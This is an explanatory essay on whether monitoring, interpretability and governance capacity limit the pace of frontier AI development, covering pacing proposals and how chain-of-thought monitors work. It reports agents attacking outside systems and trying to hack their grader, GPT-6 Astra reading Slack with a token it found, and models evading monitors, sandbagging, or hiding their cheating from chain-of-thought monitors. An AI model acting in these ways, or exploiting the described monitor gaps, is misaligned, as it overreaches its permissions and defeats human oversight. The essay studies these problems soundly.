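# Whether monitoring and interpretability capacity limits the pace of AI development

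## What is claimed, and what the terms mean

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means watching AI systems, explaining why they behave as they do, and correcting them when they go wrong. Companies, researchers and officials disagree about whether a shortage of oversight slows the development of more capable systems, and about whether it should. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that monitorability and alignment will be the immediate limiters on progress. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can tell what a model is doing from what the monitor can see. Alignment is the effort to make a model behave as its developers and users intend.

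The claim's meaning depends on the word "limiter". Engineers might use it for a bottleneck: a shipyard with plenty of steel and few welders can launch ships only as fast as the welders work, however many ships people think it should launch. But a limit can also be a rule, like a speed limit, which drivers can break. Altman used "limits" in this second sense on the same day, in a post that Landymore quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026): "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people." Superintelligence means AI well beyond human ability, and people would have to impose any limit on it.

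### Three readings of "limit"

The descriptive reading is that AI development is slower than it would otherwise be because oversight capacity is scarce. Oversight capacity means the expertise, staff, tools and authority available for understanding and correcting AI systems. Evidence for the claim would be a case in which a model arrived late, or a company held back a use of AI, and more oversight capacity would have prevented the delay. Such evidence is hard to find because outsiders rarely see the schedule a company would otherwise have kept.

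On the rule-made reading, a promise or a law stops work until oversight improves. Scarce oversight capacity does not stop work by itself, and the rule does so only for as long as somebody keeps it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, adopted a small rule of this kind on 30 November. In a passage reproduced in Reece's *Today's AI safety posts* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will not use that model for research on improving its successors. Part of the purpose is to give human researchers more time to study the new model. Amodei acknowledged that 14 days is short, and referred elsewhere in the essay to a period of 60 days or more. The people who make such a rule choose how long it lasts, and that may differ from the time needed to study a model.

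Other rules depend on a capability threshold, a level of measured ability beyond which a developer promises extra safeguards or a stop. Which of the two it promises matters for the pace of development. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the company's first general-purpose model with protections for "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI added the protections and released the model.

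The normative reading is that development should wait for oversight, whether or not it does. Amodei argues for a version of this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), saying that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. Past delays can't settle whether development should wait, because that depends on how serious the risks are compared with what would be lost by delaying, and on whether people would use the time well.

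One of these readings can be true when another is false. A law could slow development even where oversight was plentiful, and a company could lose months to a shortage of safety staff without anyone thinking the delay was good. The normative claim matters most where the descriptive claim is false, because if scarce oversight slowed development by itself, nobody would need to ask companies to slow down. A common mistake is to argue that progress will slow because people cannot monitor a model well, without showing that anyone will decide to stop or be forced to.

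A real case can involve more than one reading. Landymore reported that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei's main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The delay is partial descriptive evidence, since a date moved because safety work was behind. But protecting weights from thieves is not oversight in the strict sense, and no technical obstacle prevented a start in November. Anthropic's leaders waited because they thought they ought to, and leaders with other views could have gone ahead despite the same shortage.

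### How a frontier model is made, and where oversight looks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models existing at a given time. It is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and the arithmetic that uses them to turn input text into output text. In pretraining, a computer runs the network over an enormous collection of text, and the network assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. The computer then adjusts the weights slightly to make the fragment that came next more probable. Over a vast number of repetitions, the network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning. Engineers don't write these abilities into the model, so they can't simply look up how it does a given thing.

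The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of software. A grader, either a person or another program, scores each attempt, and the training process changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalled the mid-2023 results that gave the company confidence in training reasoning models this way at scale. These models write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or an action. The method's weakness is that it rewards whatever the grader scores highly, and a program can pass its tests without doing what the customer wanted.

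Finally, developers use the model as an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser or a command line and running it in a loop. The model writes an instruction, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next instruction. An agent can do damage before anyone has read its log. Pachocki wrote that by September 2026 reasoning models could operate computers, collaborate with people and one another, and carry out research projects.

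How much a limit slows development depends on where in this sequence it falls. Anthropic's six-week delay came before pretraining, while its 14-day rule applies once a model exists and covers one internal use of it. A company may well keep using a model internally while withholding it from customers, so a late release is weak evidence of slower development.

Monitoring means having people or other models watch what a model writes, reasons and does, in order to catch harmful or unintended behaviour. The chain of thought seems to be the most useful thing to watch. OpenAI studied how monitorable reasoning models are and found that, in almost every setting, monitoring chains of thought was substantially more effective than monitoring actions and final outputs alone. Models that reasoned for longer also tended to be easier to monitor. But according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*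 (2026), GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, performs better and is also better at avoiding monitoring. If that pattern held, progress would reduce oversight capacity, because the same staff and tools would catch less with each new model.

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain why it behaves as it does. Researchers examine the numbers inside the network as it processes text, which can include information that never appears in the output. A monitor can flag a bad action without identifying its cause, while an interpretability researcher might find the cause of a behaviour but be far too slow to catch it in progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it".

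Governance concerns people and institutions more than models. It determines who may start a training run, which tests must precede a release, what a company must disclose and who can order a halt. One recent proposal is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to a company's systems and staff. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Without some arrangement like this, the public can only take a company's word that it kept a promise to slow down.

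The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. It can widen even without cuts to budgets or research staff, because there are more models, they do more, and less time passes between them.

### The pacing problem

Scholars of technology law use the term "pacing problem" for technology changing faster than the institutions that regulate it. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) traces the idea to work by David Collingridge in 1980 and by Gary Marchant and colleagues in 2011. It applies the idea to AI, arguing that by the time anyone has formally identified a fault, developers have moved on by several generations of model. Collingridge described a dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is so entrenched that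 changing it is too expensive.

Company leaders now describe their industry in these terms. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. Amodei writes that four years earlier models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code the big AI companies use.

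The pacing problem is the observation that technology does not wait for law, which counts, if anything, against the descriptive reading. When a technology does wait, the reason is usually a rule. New medicines reach pharmacies late because the law forbids their sale before approval, not because a shortage of inspectors slows the chemistry. The claim about AI goes further than the pacing problem, because the lag is inside companies as well as between companies and the state. Lawmakers who fell behind the car industry could at least ask manufacturers how an engine worked, but the developers of frontier models do not fully understand how their own models work. A lag inside a company might slow it down in a way that slow lawmaking would not, so the descriptive reading is most likely to hold there.

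### From the 2023 letter to November 2026

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Gizmodo reported that more than 33,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. Developers ignored it, and OpenAI later released GPT-4o and GPT-5.

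Amodei later objected to the 2023 proposal because nobody had a good answer for how to use the time a pause would provide. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This resembles the early stage of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology is still easy to control but people do not yet know what they need to control. Amodei thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. His argument is reasonable, but a critic could reply that a pause also gives legislators time to draft laws, which they can do without a deceptive model to study.

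The Future of Life Institute released another statement in 2025, which had over 50,000 signatories by the AI Safety Newsletter's count. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. This replaced the earlier six-month timeframe with a condition that was partly about oversight.

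The next appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from inside the companies. Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed it on 28 July 2026. They included Amodei, Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the text. The count soon passed 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (2026).

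The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing here means holding the growth of capabilities to a rate that safety work can match. They did not call for a pause or for any slowing at the time. Their reason was that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They said industry and governments might need the option to gain time, but the tools for doing so did not exist.

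That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the descriptive reading, because people who expected scarce oversight to hold development back would have had little reason to sign. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment preparedness at OpenAI, added a personal comment saying that efforts to reduce the risks may not keep up with new models every couple of weeks. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government became involved.

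Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the morning of 12 September. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Altman agreed at half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction that evening but said the details needed work. Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators to OpenAI, in a post reproduced in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026). David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, the episode was a bid to capture the regulators or an election-season stunt. This is a fair test, and Altman had accepted its premise when he told reporters that OpenAI did not need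 to wait for legislation before addressing safety.

By 30 November the leaders had moved from agreeing that development should slow to proposing different rules. Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day. According to Reece, Amodei worries about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry about how much smarter than people it should become.

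Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on a series of capability thresholds and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards suffice. Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that, under their proposal, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman's remark about limiters could therefore be a prediction about policy as much as about engineering, since monitorability would limit progress by rule if companies adopted such a threshold. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the essay, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That doesn't follow logically, since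 a limit that rises with the evidence for safety can still constrain companies at any given time, but it is more defensible as a description of what constrained OpenAI on 30 November.

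## How a shortage of oversight could slow development

A company can train and use an AI model that nobody has properly checked, so a shortage of oversight does not slow development by itself. It does so only if something else makes the missing checks cause delays.

### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) sets out a model of the shortage in AI research where AI systems do part of the work, such as writing code or running experiments. It defines oversight as the extent to which people understand that work and exercise informed control over it, for example by reviewing code for errors. An engineer who has the authority to approve changes but doesn't understand them therefore has little oversight.

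In the model, the oversight gap is the amount of oversight the process needs (oversight demand) minus the amount people provide in practice (oversight achieved). The model subtracts oversight achieved rather than oversight capacity because a company can have experts and good monitoring tools but make little use of them. Chan and colleagues give cost and negligence as possible reasons for this underuse.

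Suppose AI agents at a company make 1,000 changes a week that need review. The staff have time to review 600 but review only 400, leaving 600 unreviewed. The company would need more reviewers or better tools to review 400 of those, but managers could assign the other 200 to existing staff immediately.

Demand is the hardest quantity to determine. More review may make research safer, but it also takes money and time, and people weigh these differently. Two people could therefore agree on everything that happens inside a company and still disagree about whether it has a gap. For this reason, Chan and colleagues look at changes in demand and leave its absolute level open.

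Automation could ease the shortage of oversight. If AI takes over routine coding, researchers have more time for review. AI agents also leave logs and chains of thought that make their work easier to audit than a person's, and a company can watch them continuously, which human employees would not tolerate. But agents produce more work per hour for people to check, and some of their results may be hard for people to follow. Researchers who stop writing code may lose the detailed knowledge that lets them spot mistakes. Companies might also use the time that automation frees to work on capabilities, which would raise the demand for oversight again.

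This model does not determine the speed of research. A company with a large oversight gap could be moving quickly, possibly in part because it skips review.

### From a gap to a delay

A shortage of oversight could slow development most directly by letting errors go unnoticed. An agent might make a mistake in the program that scores an experiment, so that a useless technique appears to work. Researchers could then build on the result for months before a disappointing training run forces them to go back over their work. A model that deliberately sabotaged experiments would do similar damage. This kind of delay doesn't require any rule, so it would support the descriptive reading.

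Wasted effort gives managers a reason to catch errors that spoil the research, but much less reason to look for hidden misbehaviour. A model might do excellent research while concealing what it would do with more freedom, and that concealment would not slow the company down.

Customers can also refuse to use what they can't check. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguished two kinds of agent with 70% accuracy. One succeeds every time on the same 70% of tasks, so a business can use it for those. The other has a 30% chance of failing at any task, so somebody has to check everything it does. Narayanan's team measured how consistently agents perform, how they cope with small changes in their surroundings, whether they can tell that they have failed, and whether people can repair the damage. Across about two years of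 models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

An insurer faces a similar problem, because it cannot sensibly price failures that nobody can predict. Lost sales would leave a developer with less money for its next model, and possibly less data. As Cotra and Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, developers of products such as self-driving cars need to see them fail in real conditions, and people may be reluctant to be test subjects.

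So far this reluctance does not seem to have left developers short of customers or money. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week and that developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. They also warned that malfunctions can erode trust and hinder adoption, so the effect could grow. But a company does not need outside customers or insurers to agree before it uses a model for its own research, which is the use most likely to speed up development.

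A rule can delay development even when the shortage of oversight does not otherwise hurt the company. For this to happen, someone has to set a written condition for the next step, check whether the company has met it, and have the authority to stop the work if it has not. OpenAI has stated such a condition in general terms. In a passage that Narayanan quoted in September 2026, the company said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", and that the decision must depend partly on people's ability to keep control.

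Such rules depend on oversight to trigger them. Bengio and colleagues reported that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A company with poor tests could pass a capability threshold without knowing it, and the shortage of oversight would then remove the delay that the rule was supposed to create.

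### What human review does to the speed of research

A simple calculation shows how much review could matter. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from any company.

Let a research project take one unit of time, and let h be the share of it that people spend on review. AI makes everything else k times faster, while review takes as long as before. The project now takes h + (1 − h)/k, and the total speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

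speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

If review takes a tenth of a project's time and AI makes the rest ten times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of its original time, a speed-up of about 5.3. Making the rest a hundred times faster raises the overall speed-up only to about 9.2. However fast the rest becomes, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1 divided by review's share of the original time, which here is 10.

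| Share of time spent on review (h) | Speed-up when k = 10 | Speed-up when k = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program. Economists have reached a similar conclusion about growth. According to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, Aghion, Jones and Jones showed that steps in producing ideas can become bottlenecks, so automating most of the tasks has very different effects from automating all of them.

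As AI gets faster, review's share of the project's time rises from a tenth to more than half when k is 10 and about 92% when k is 100. A manager trying to save time would see little else to cut. Halving review makes the whole project 31% faster when k is 10 and 83% faster when k is 100, so the temptation to cut it grows as AI improves.

Extra errors would offset some of the gain from reducing review, but perhaps not enough to deter anyone. When k is 100, a company that counted only research output would still benefit from halving its review unless the additional errors wasted more than about 45% of its work.

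The formula assumes that other work stops during review, but people can often check one experiment while the next one runs. It also assumes a fixed amount of review, though stranger results might need more. A company could halve h by checking less, but it would be better to give reviewers tools that let them check twice as fast. Both changes shorten the schedule by the same amount, so the schedule alone doesn't show whether a company has improved its review or weakened it.

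### Amodei's argument for pacing

When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, he did not expect errors or wary customers to bring it about. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has been advancing much faster, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. Left unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it.
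2. Existing agents already misbehave in ways that would be catastrophic in more capable systems, and such systems could be 6–12 months away.
3. With more time, researchers could make AI much safer.
4. If companies coordinate, they can gain this time without giving up their commercial advantage or the United States' lead.
5. Therefore, companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities.

There is some outside evidence for the acceleration. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio noted that Anthropic had commissioned the work, had redacted the most useful evidence, and was about to sell shares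 to the public. These are good reasons to want the evidence published, but they do not show that the estimate is wrong.

Narayanan doubts that automation speeds up development as much as Amodei infers. He points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all of their code but deliver software only moderately faster. He is disputing the cause that Amodei gives, and scores could still be rising quickly for other reasons. A bigger problem with the premise that capabilities are improving faster than oversight is that Amodei offers no measure of how fast oversight is improving. Chan and colleagues suggest that oversight might improve more slowly because AI may be less able to speed up safety research, since safety is harder to measure than capability, especially if models hide their misbehaviour.

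Amodei cites an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence of misbehaviour. By his account, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack its grader. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

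The incident is strong evidence that agents can go badly wrong, particularly as Amodei says that milder cases have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. The date is much less certain. Amodei calls it a worry, and it depends on misalignment staying about as bad while capabilities grow, and on attackers gaining more than defenders. But he wrote in November that AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against other AI. Chan and colleagues leave open whether automated research would produce the means of attack or defence first.

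The part of the argument about extra time has drawn the most criticism. Amodei had himself objected to the 2023 pause by asking "what would you do with the extra time?" He now answers that researchers would study today's models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. The public would also have longer to decide how it wants people to use the technology. He does not say how large the risk is now or how far it would fall.

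In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gave the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. The forecasting group doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

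Much of this disagreement depends on whether future models will fail in the same ways as present ones. If they will, a year spent studying present models should teach researchers a lot. But if superintelligent systems will fail in new ways, Amodei's own comparison with studying human psychology through bacteria counts against him, because today's models might reveal just as little about those systems. Nobody can run the experiment that would settle this, which is a reason to treat "a year or two" as an informed guess.

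Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei would slow to 50, while Häggström would stop the car. The comparison omits Amodei's main reason for slowing, which is that more time would help researchers understand what lies ahead. It is fairer as a comment on how little Anthropic has promised. Häggström assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the dangerous stage. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would then add a total of 84 days, even if each day of waiting delayed the next model by a full day. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment and a first small step.

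*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer CA23, estimated that Anthropic would probably end up with less than a month's lead to use for alignment work. If so, a company acting alone could not slow down for a year without falling behind, and Amodei does make this premise conditional on coordination. Lifland thinks coordination among American companies would not be enough either, because the United States' lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he considers necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

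Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, added that support for pacing may be sincere, but that pacing would also serve the leading companies' strategic interests. That does not make the argument for pacing unsound, but people who stand to gain from a slowdown should not be the only ones who decide what form it takes. The laws that Amodei proposed in November would at least bring in outside assessors.

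### Compute, ideas, data and slow adoption

A company that reviewed nothing would still face other limits. Experiments need computing power, and a faster researcher may just wait longer for a free chip. Bengio and colleagues thought in February 2026 that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow for lack of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. METR's estimate suggests acceleration, but it covers only one company and does not rule out a later shortage.

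Suppose that, in the earlier example, review takes 10% of a project and waiting for scarce chips takes another 30%, and that AI can speed up neither. The maximum speedup then falls from 10 times to 2.5 times. Halving review would raise it only to about 2.9 times, and eliminating review would raise it to about 3.3. The company would therefore gain far more from buying chips than from cutting review.

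Outsiders would struggle to tell what limits a company's pace. If research doubles in speed while review takes as long as before, review might originally have taken half the total time, with AI making everything else almost instantaneous. Or review might have taken a tenth of the total, with AI making the rest a little over twice as fast. The overall speedup is the same in both cases, so even a perfect measurement of it would not show whether oversight was slowing the company down.

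New algorithms require ideas as well as chips. Narayanan describes what he calls the production-progress paradox, in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He thinks AI could make this worse, because researchers who rely on similar models may converge on similar ideas. He also says it is probably too early to know whether this will hurt the companies that have turned to AI-led research.

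The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they distinguish inventing new methods from developing products, deciding to adopt them, and spreading them through the economy. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, so they expect transformative effects to take decades. In his keynote, Narayanan recalled that factory owners at first swapped their steam engines for electric ones and gained little. It took 40 years to work out how to rearrange the factory around electricity. He also cited medicine, where clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10–15 years, however quickly a computer suggests a drug.

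Narayanan's account of software engineering fits the speed-up formula well. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job, so even instantaneous coding would make the whole job just one and a half times faster. The rest includes deciding what to build, testing, installing and maintaining it, and understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. That last task is a form of oversight, so his account partly overlaps with the oversight claim it supposedly rivals.

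Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is also more about AI's effects on society than about the pace of research. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up essay from September 2025, they wrote that they expect impacts to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They were replying in part to Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, who was surprised that they had written so little about recursive self-improvement. They answered that a system cannot overcome external obstacles by improving its own design. Their view is compatible with Amodei's claim that capabilities are accelerating, but they disagree with him about how much that acceleration matters, because they hold that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it.

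The incident that alarmed Amodei is some evidence against that position. A grader was scoring the agents, which suggests that they were in training or under test rather than working for a customer, yet they attacked outside systems. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not prevent such attacks. One incident with little damage does not refute a theory about the whole economy, but it suggests that some risks arise before deployment.

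Better evidence might narrow the dispute, but Bengio and colleagues write that evidence about risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess, while capabilities change quickly. Even for well-documented harms, such as scams and blackmail using AI-generated content, there is limited systematic data on how common and severe they are. This creates what they call an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench ineffective measures if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait.

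Narayanan has since said when he would worry about development itself. His September note welcomed the human bottleneck in AI research as essential for staying in control, and said that people need not approve every task so long as they can intervene at enough points. He thinks this balance could break down under "full" recursive self-improvement, a closed loop in which AI builds its successors without people. In the terms of the illustration, h is then zero and review no longer sets a ceiling. Narayanan considers such a loop a better target for regulation than the amount of compute a company uses, which suggests that he does not expect the human bottleneck to last on its own.

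## Monitoring what models reason and do

People can intervene in an agent's work only if they know something is wrong. Agents produce far more text than people could read, so companies have other models read it and pass on whatever looks suspicious to staff. This takes computing power and staff time that could otherwise go into research.

### From the log to the halt

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a system and gives examples of what it flags. In one, from a simulation of agents doing OpenAI's own programming work, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access token in the settings of a running service and, without the user's explicit permission, used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat program.

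To catch a case like this, software records the user's request, the agent's chain of thought, every command the agent sends to a tool and every result. A second model, the monitor, then reads the record, assigns any misbehaviour to one of 11 categories and rates its severity from 0 to 4. Low ratings cover faults such as overstating how well a task went. Severity 3, which the Slack case received, means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Severity 4 is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has seen that rating only in false alarms and artificial tests.

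Inside OpenAI, the system also gives each problem a priority. It pages the security team about the highest-priority problems, and people can then stop the work. Less urgent problems wait. When customers use Astra, the system can pause or end a conversation without waiting for a person. In some products, the user then reads an explanation and decides whether the agent may continue.

The monitor checks actions while the agent keeps working, so harm can occur before it intervenes. A pause is therefore most useful in a long task, where one bad action might lead to others, and least useful against a single irreversible step, such as sending out confidential files. Some requests reach OpenAI without an identifier that links them to earlier ones. The system can still send an alert about these, but it can't piece together the whole task or pause it automatically.

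The alternative is to make the agent wait while its actions are checked. Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, has a second model review certain risky commands and block those it classifies as unsafe. This stops harm before it happens, but the agent is idle during each check, so checking every action would also slow down legitimate work.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reported on an earlier monitor that OpenAI ran on its internal coding agents for five months. Out of tens of millions of records, about 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation reached the top alert level. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. That is a good sign, but it is weak evidence that the monitor catches misconduct that is hard to see, because employees only report what they notice.

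### Missed cases and false alarms

When serious misconduct is rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that agents carry out a million tasks a day and seriously misbehave in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the others raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one in a hundred alarms is real. If a person needs five minutes to read each case, reviewing the alarms takes 841 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 105 people.

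The company could use a stricter setting that flags only the clearest cases. Suppose the monitor then catches 60% of the bad tasks and wrongly flags 0.05% of the others. The company could instead keep the sensitive setting and have another model check the alarms before any person sees them. Suppose this model passes on 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones.

| Arrangement | Bad tasks caught | Bad tasks missed | False alarms people read | Human review per day |
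|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive monitor | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 841 hours |
| Strict monitor | 60 | 40 | 500 | 47 hours |
| Sensitive monitor plus automatic check | 81 | 19 | 500 | 48 hours |

The automatic check catches 21 more bad tasks than the strict monitor and adds less than two hours of reading. But similar models may flag the same innocent actions, in which case the check would remove far fewer false alarms. It also can't catch the ten cases that the sensitive monitor missed.

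Better-behaved agents would hardly reduce the time spent on review. If only ten tasks in the million were bad, using the sensitive monitor alone would still require 834 hours of reading, and only nine of the roughly 10,000 alarms would be real. The number of tasks matters much more, because doubling it doubles the review time.

In OpenAI's simulation, which compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 tasks, the monitor gave 34 of Astra's tasks (0.063%) a severity of 3 and 13.62% a severity of 1 or 2. At those rates, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags, which people could read in 52 hours at five minutes each. The minor flags would take more than 11,000 hours, or one eight-hour day for about 1,400 reviewers, so a company would surely leave most of them to software. The flag rates also don't measure how much misconduct the monitor missed. To estimate that,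 researchers have to set up cases in which they already know what the model did.

### Why written reasoning is useful evidence

An agent's actions often leave its reasons unclear. A model that does badly on a safety test may lack the ability, or it may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Its answers could look identical either way, but its chain of thought might contain the plan to underperform.

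In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called chain-of-thought monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), they see it as an excellent tool that developers have by good luck.

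Chains of thought happen to be useful for monitoring because of how reasoning models work. A network does a limited amount of computation for each fragment of text it produces, so it has to keep intermediate results somewhere when solving a long problem, and the chain of thought is the obvious place. Training favours reasoning that leads to high-scoring answers. If only the answers are scored, a model gains nothing directly by making its reasoning look innocent. Pachocki writes that OpenAI tries not to supervise the reasoning process for this reason. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning presentable.

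In *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers made a chain-of-thought monitor part of the training reward. A little of this training made agents more capable and better behaved. With too much, the agents still cheated their grader at a significant rate but no longer revealed the intention in their reasoning. Training a model not to express bad intentions in its chain of thought can therefore remove the evidence of misbehaviour without stopping it.

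Developers can also apply this pressure by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* lists several ways monitorability might be lost, including reasoning that leaks into the text a grader scores and models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. Even when the grader never sees the reasoning, habits learned for the graded answer may carry over to it, because the same network writes both. The paper adds a cause of its own, rewards that don't match what the developer wants.

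### How researchers measure monitorability

In December 2025 OpenAI published 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, in which researchers can compare a monitor's judgement with the truth. Some test whether the monitor can tell that a hint changed the model's answer. Others use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that needs a particular theorem, and test whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor has to predict a property of the result that researchers can measure, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

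In its simplest form, the main score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.81, while one that flags every case scores zero because it clears none of the innocent ones.

OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly monitorable, though monitorability was very low on one test of whether models adjust their moral judgements to please users. Over two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. Giving the monitor more computing time improved its judgement, and the improvement was faster when the monitor could read the chain of thought. Asking the model afterwards whether it had done anything questionable also helped. The model revealed more in its reasoning about that question than in its reply,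 which suggests that a monitor should not rely on the reply alone.

These results had limits that have since become important. OpenAI had data from only two large training runs, and it warned that much larger runs might reduce monitorability. The tests might also be unrealistic, or models might recognise them as tests. OpenAI later released datasets and code so that other developers could report comparable results.

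### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

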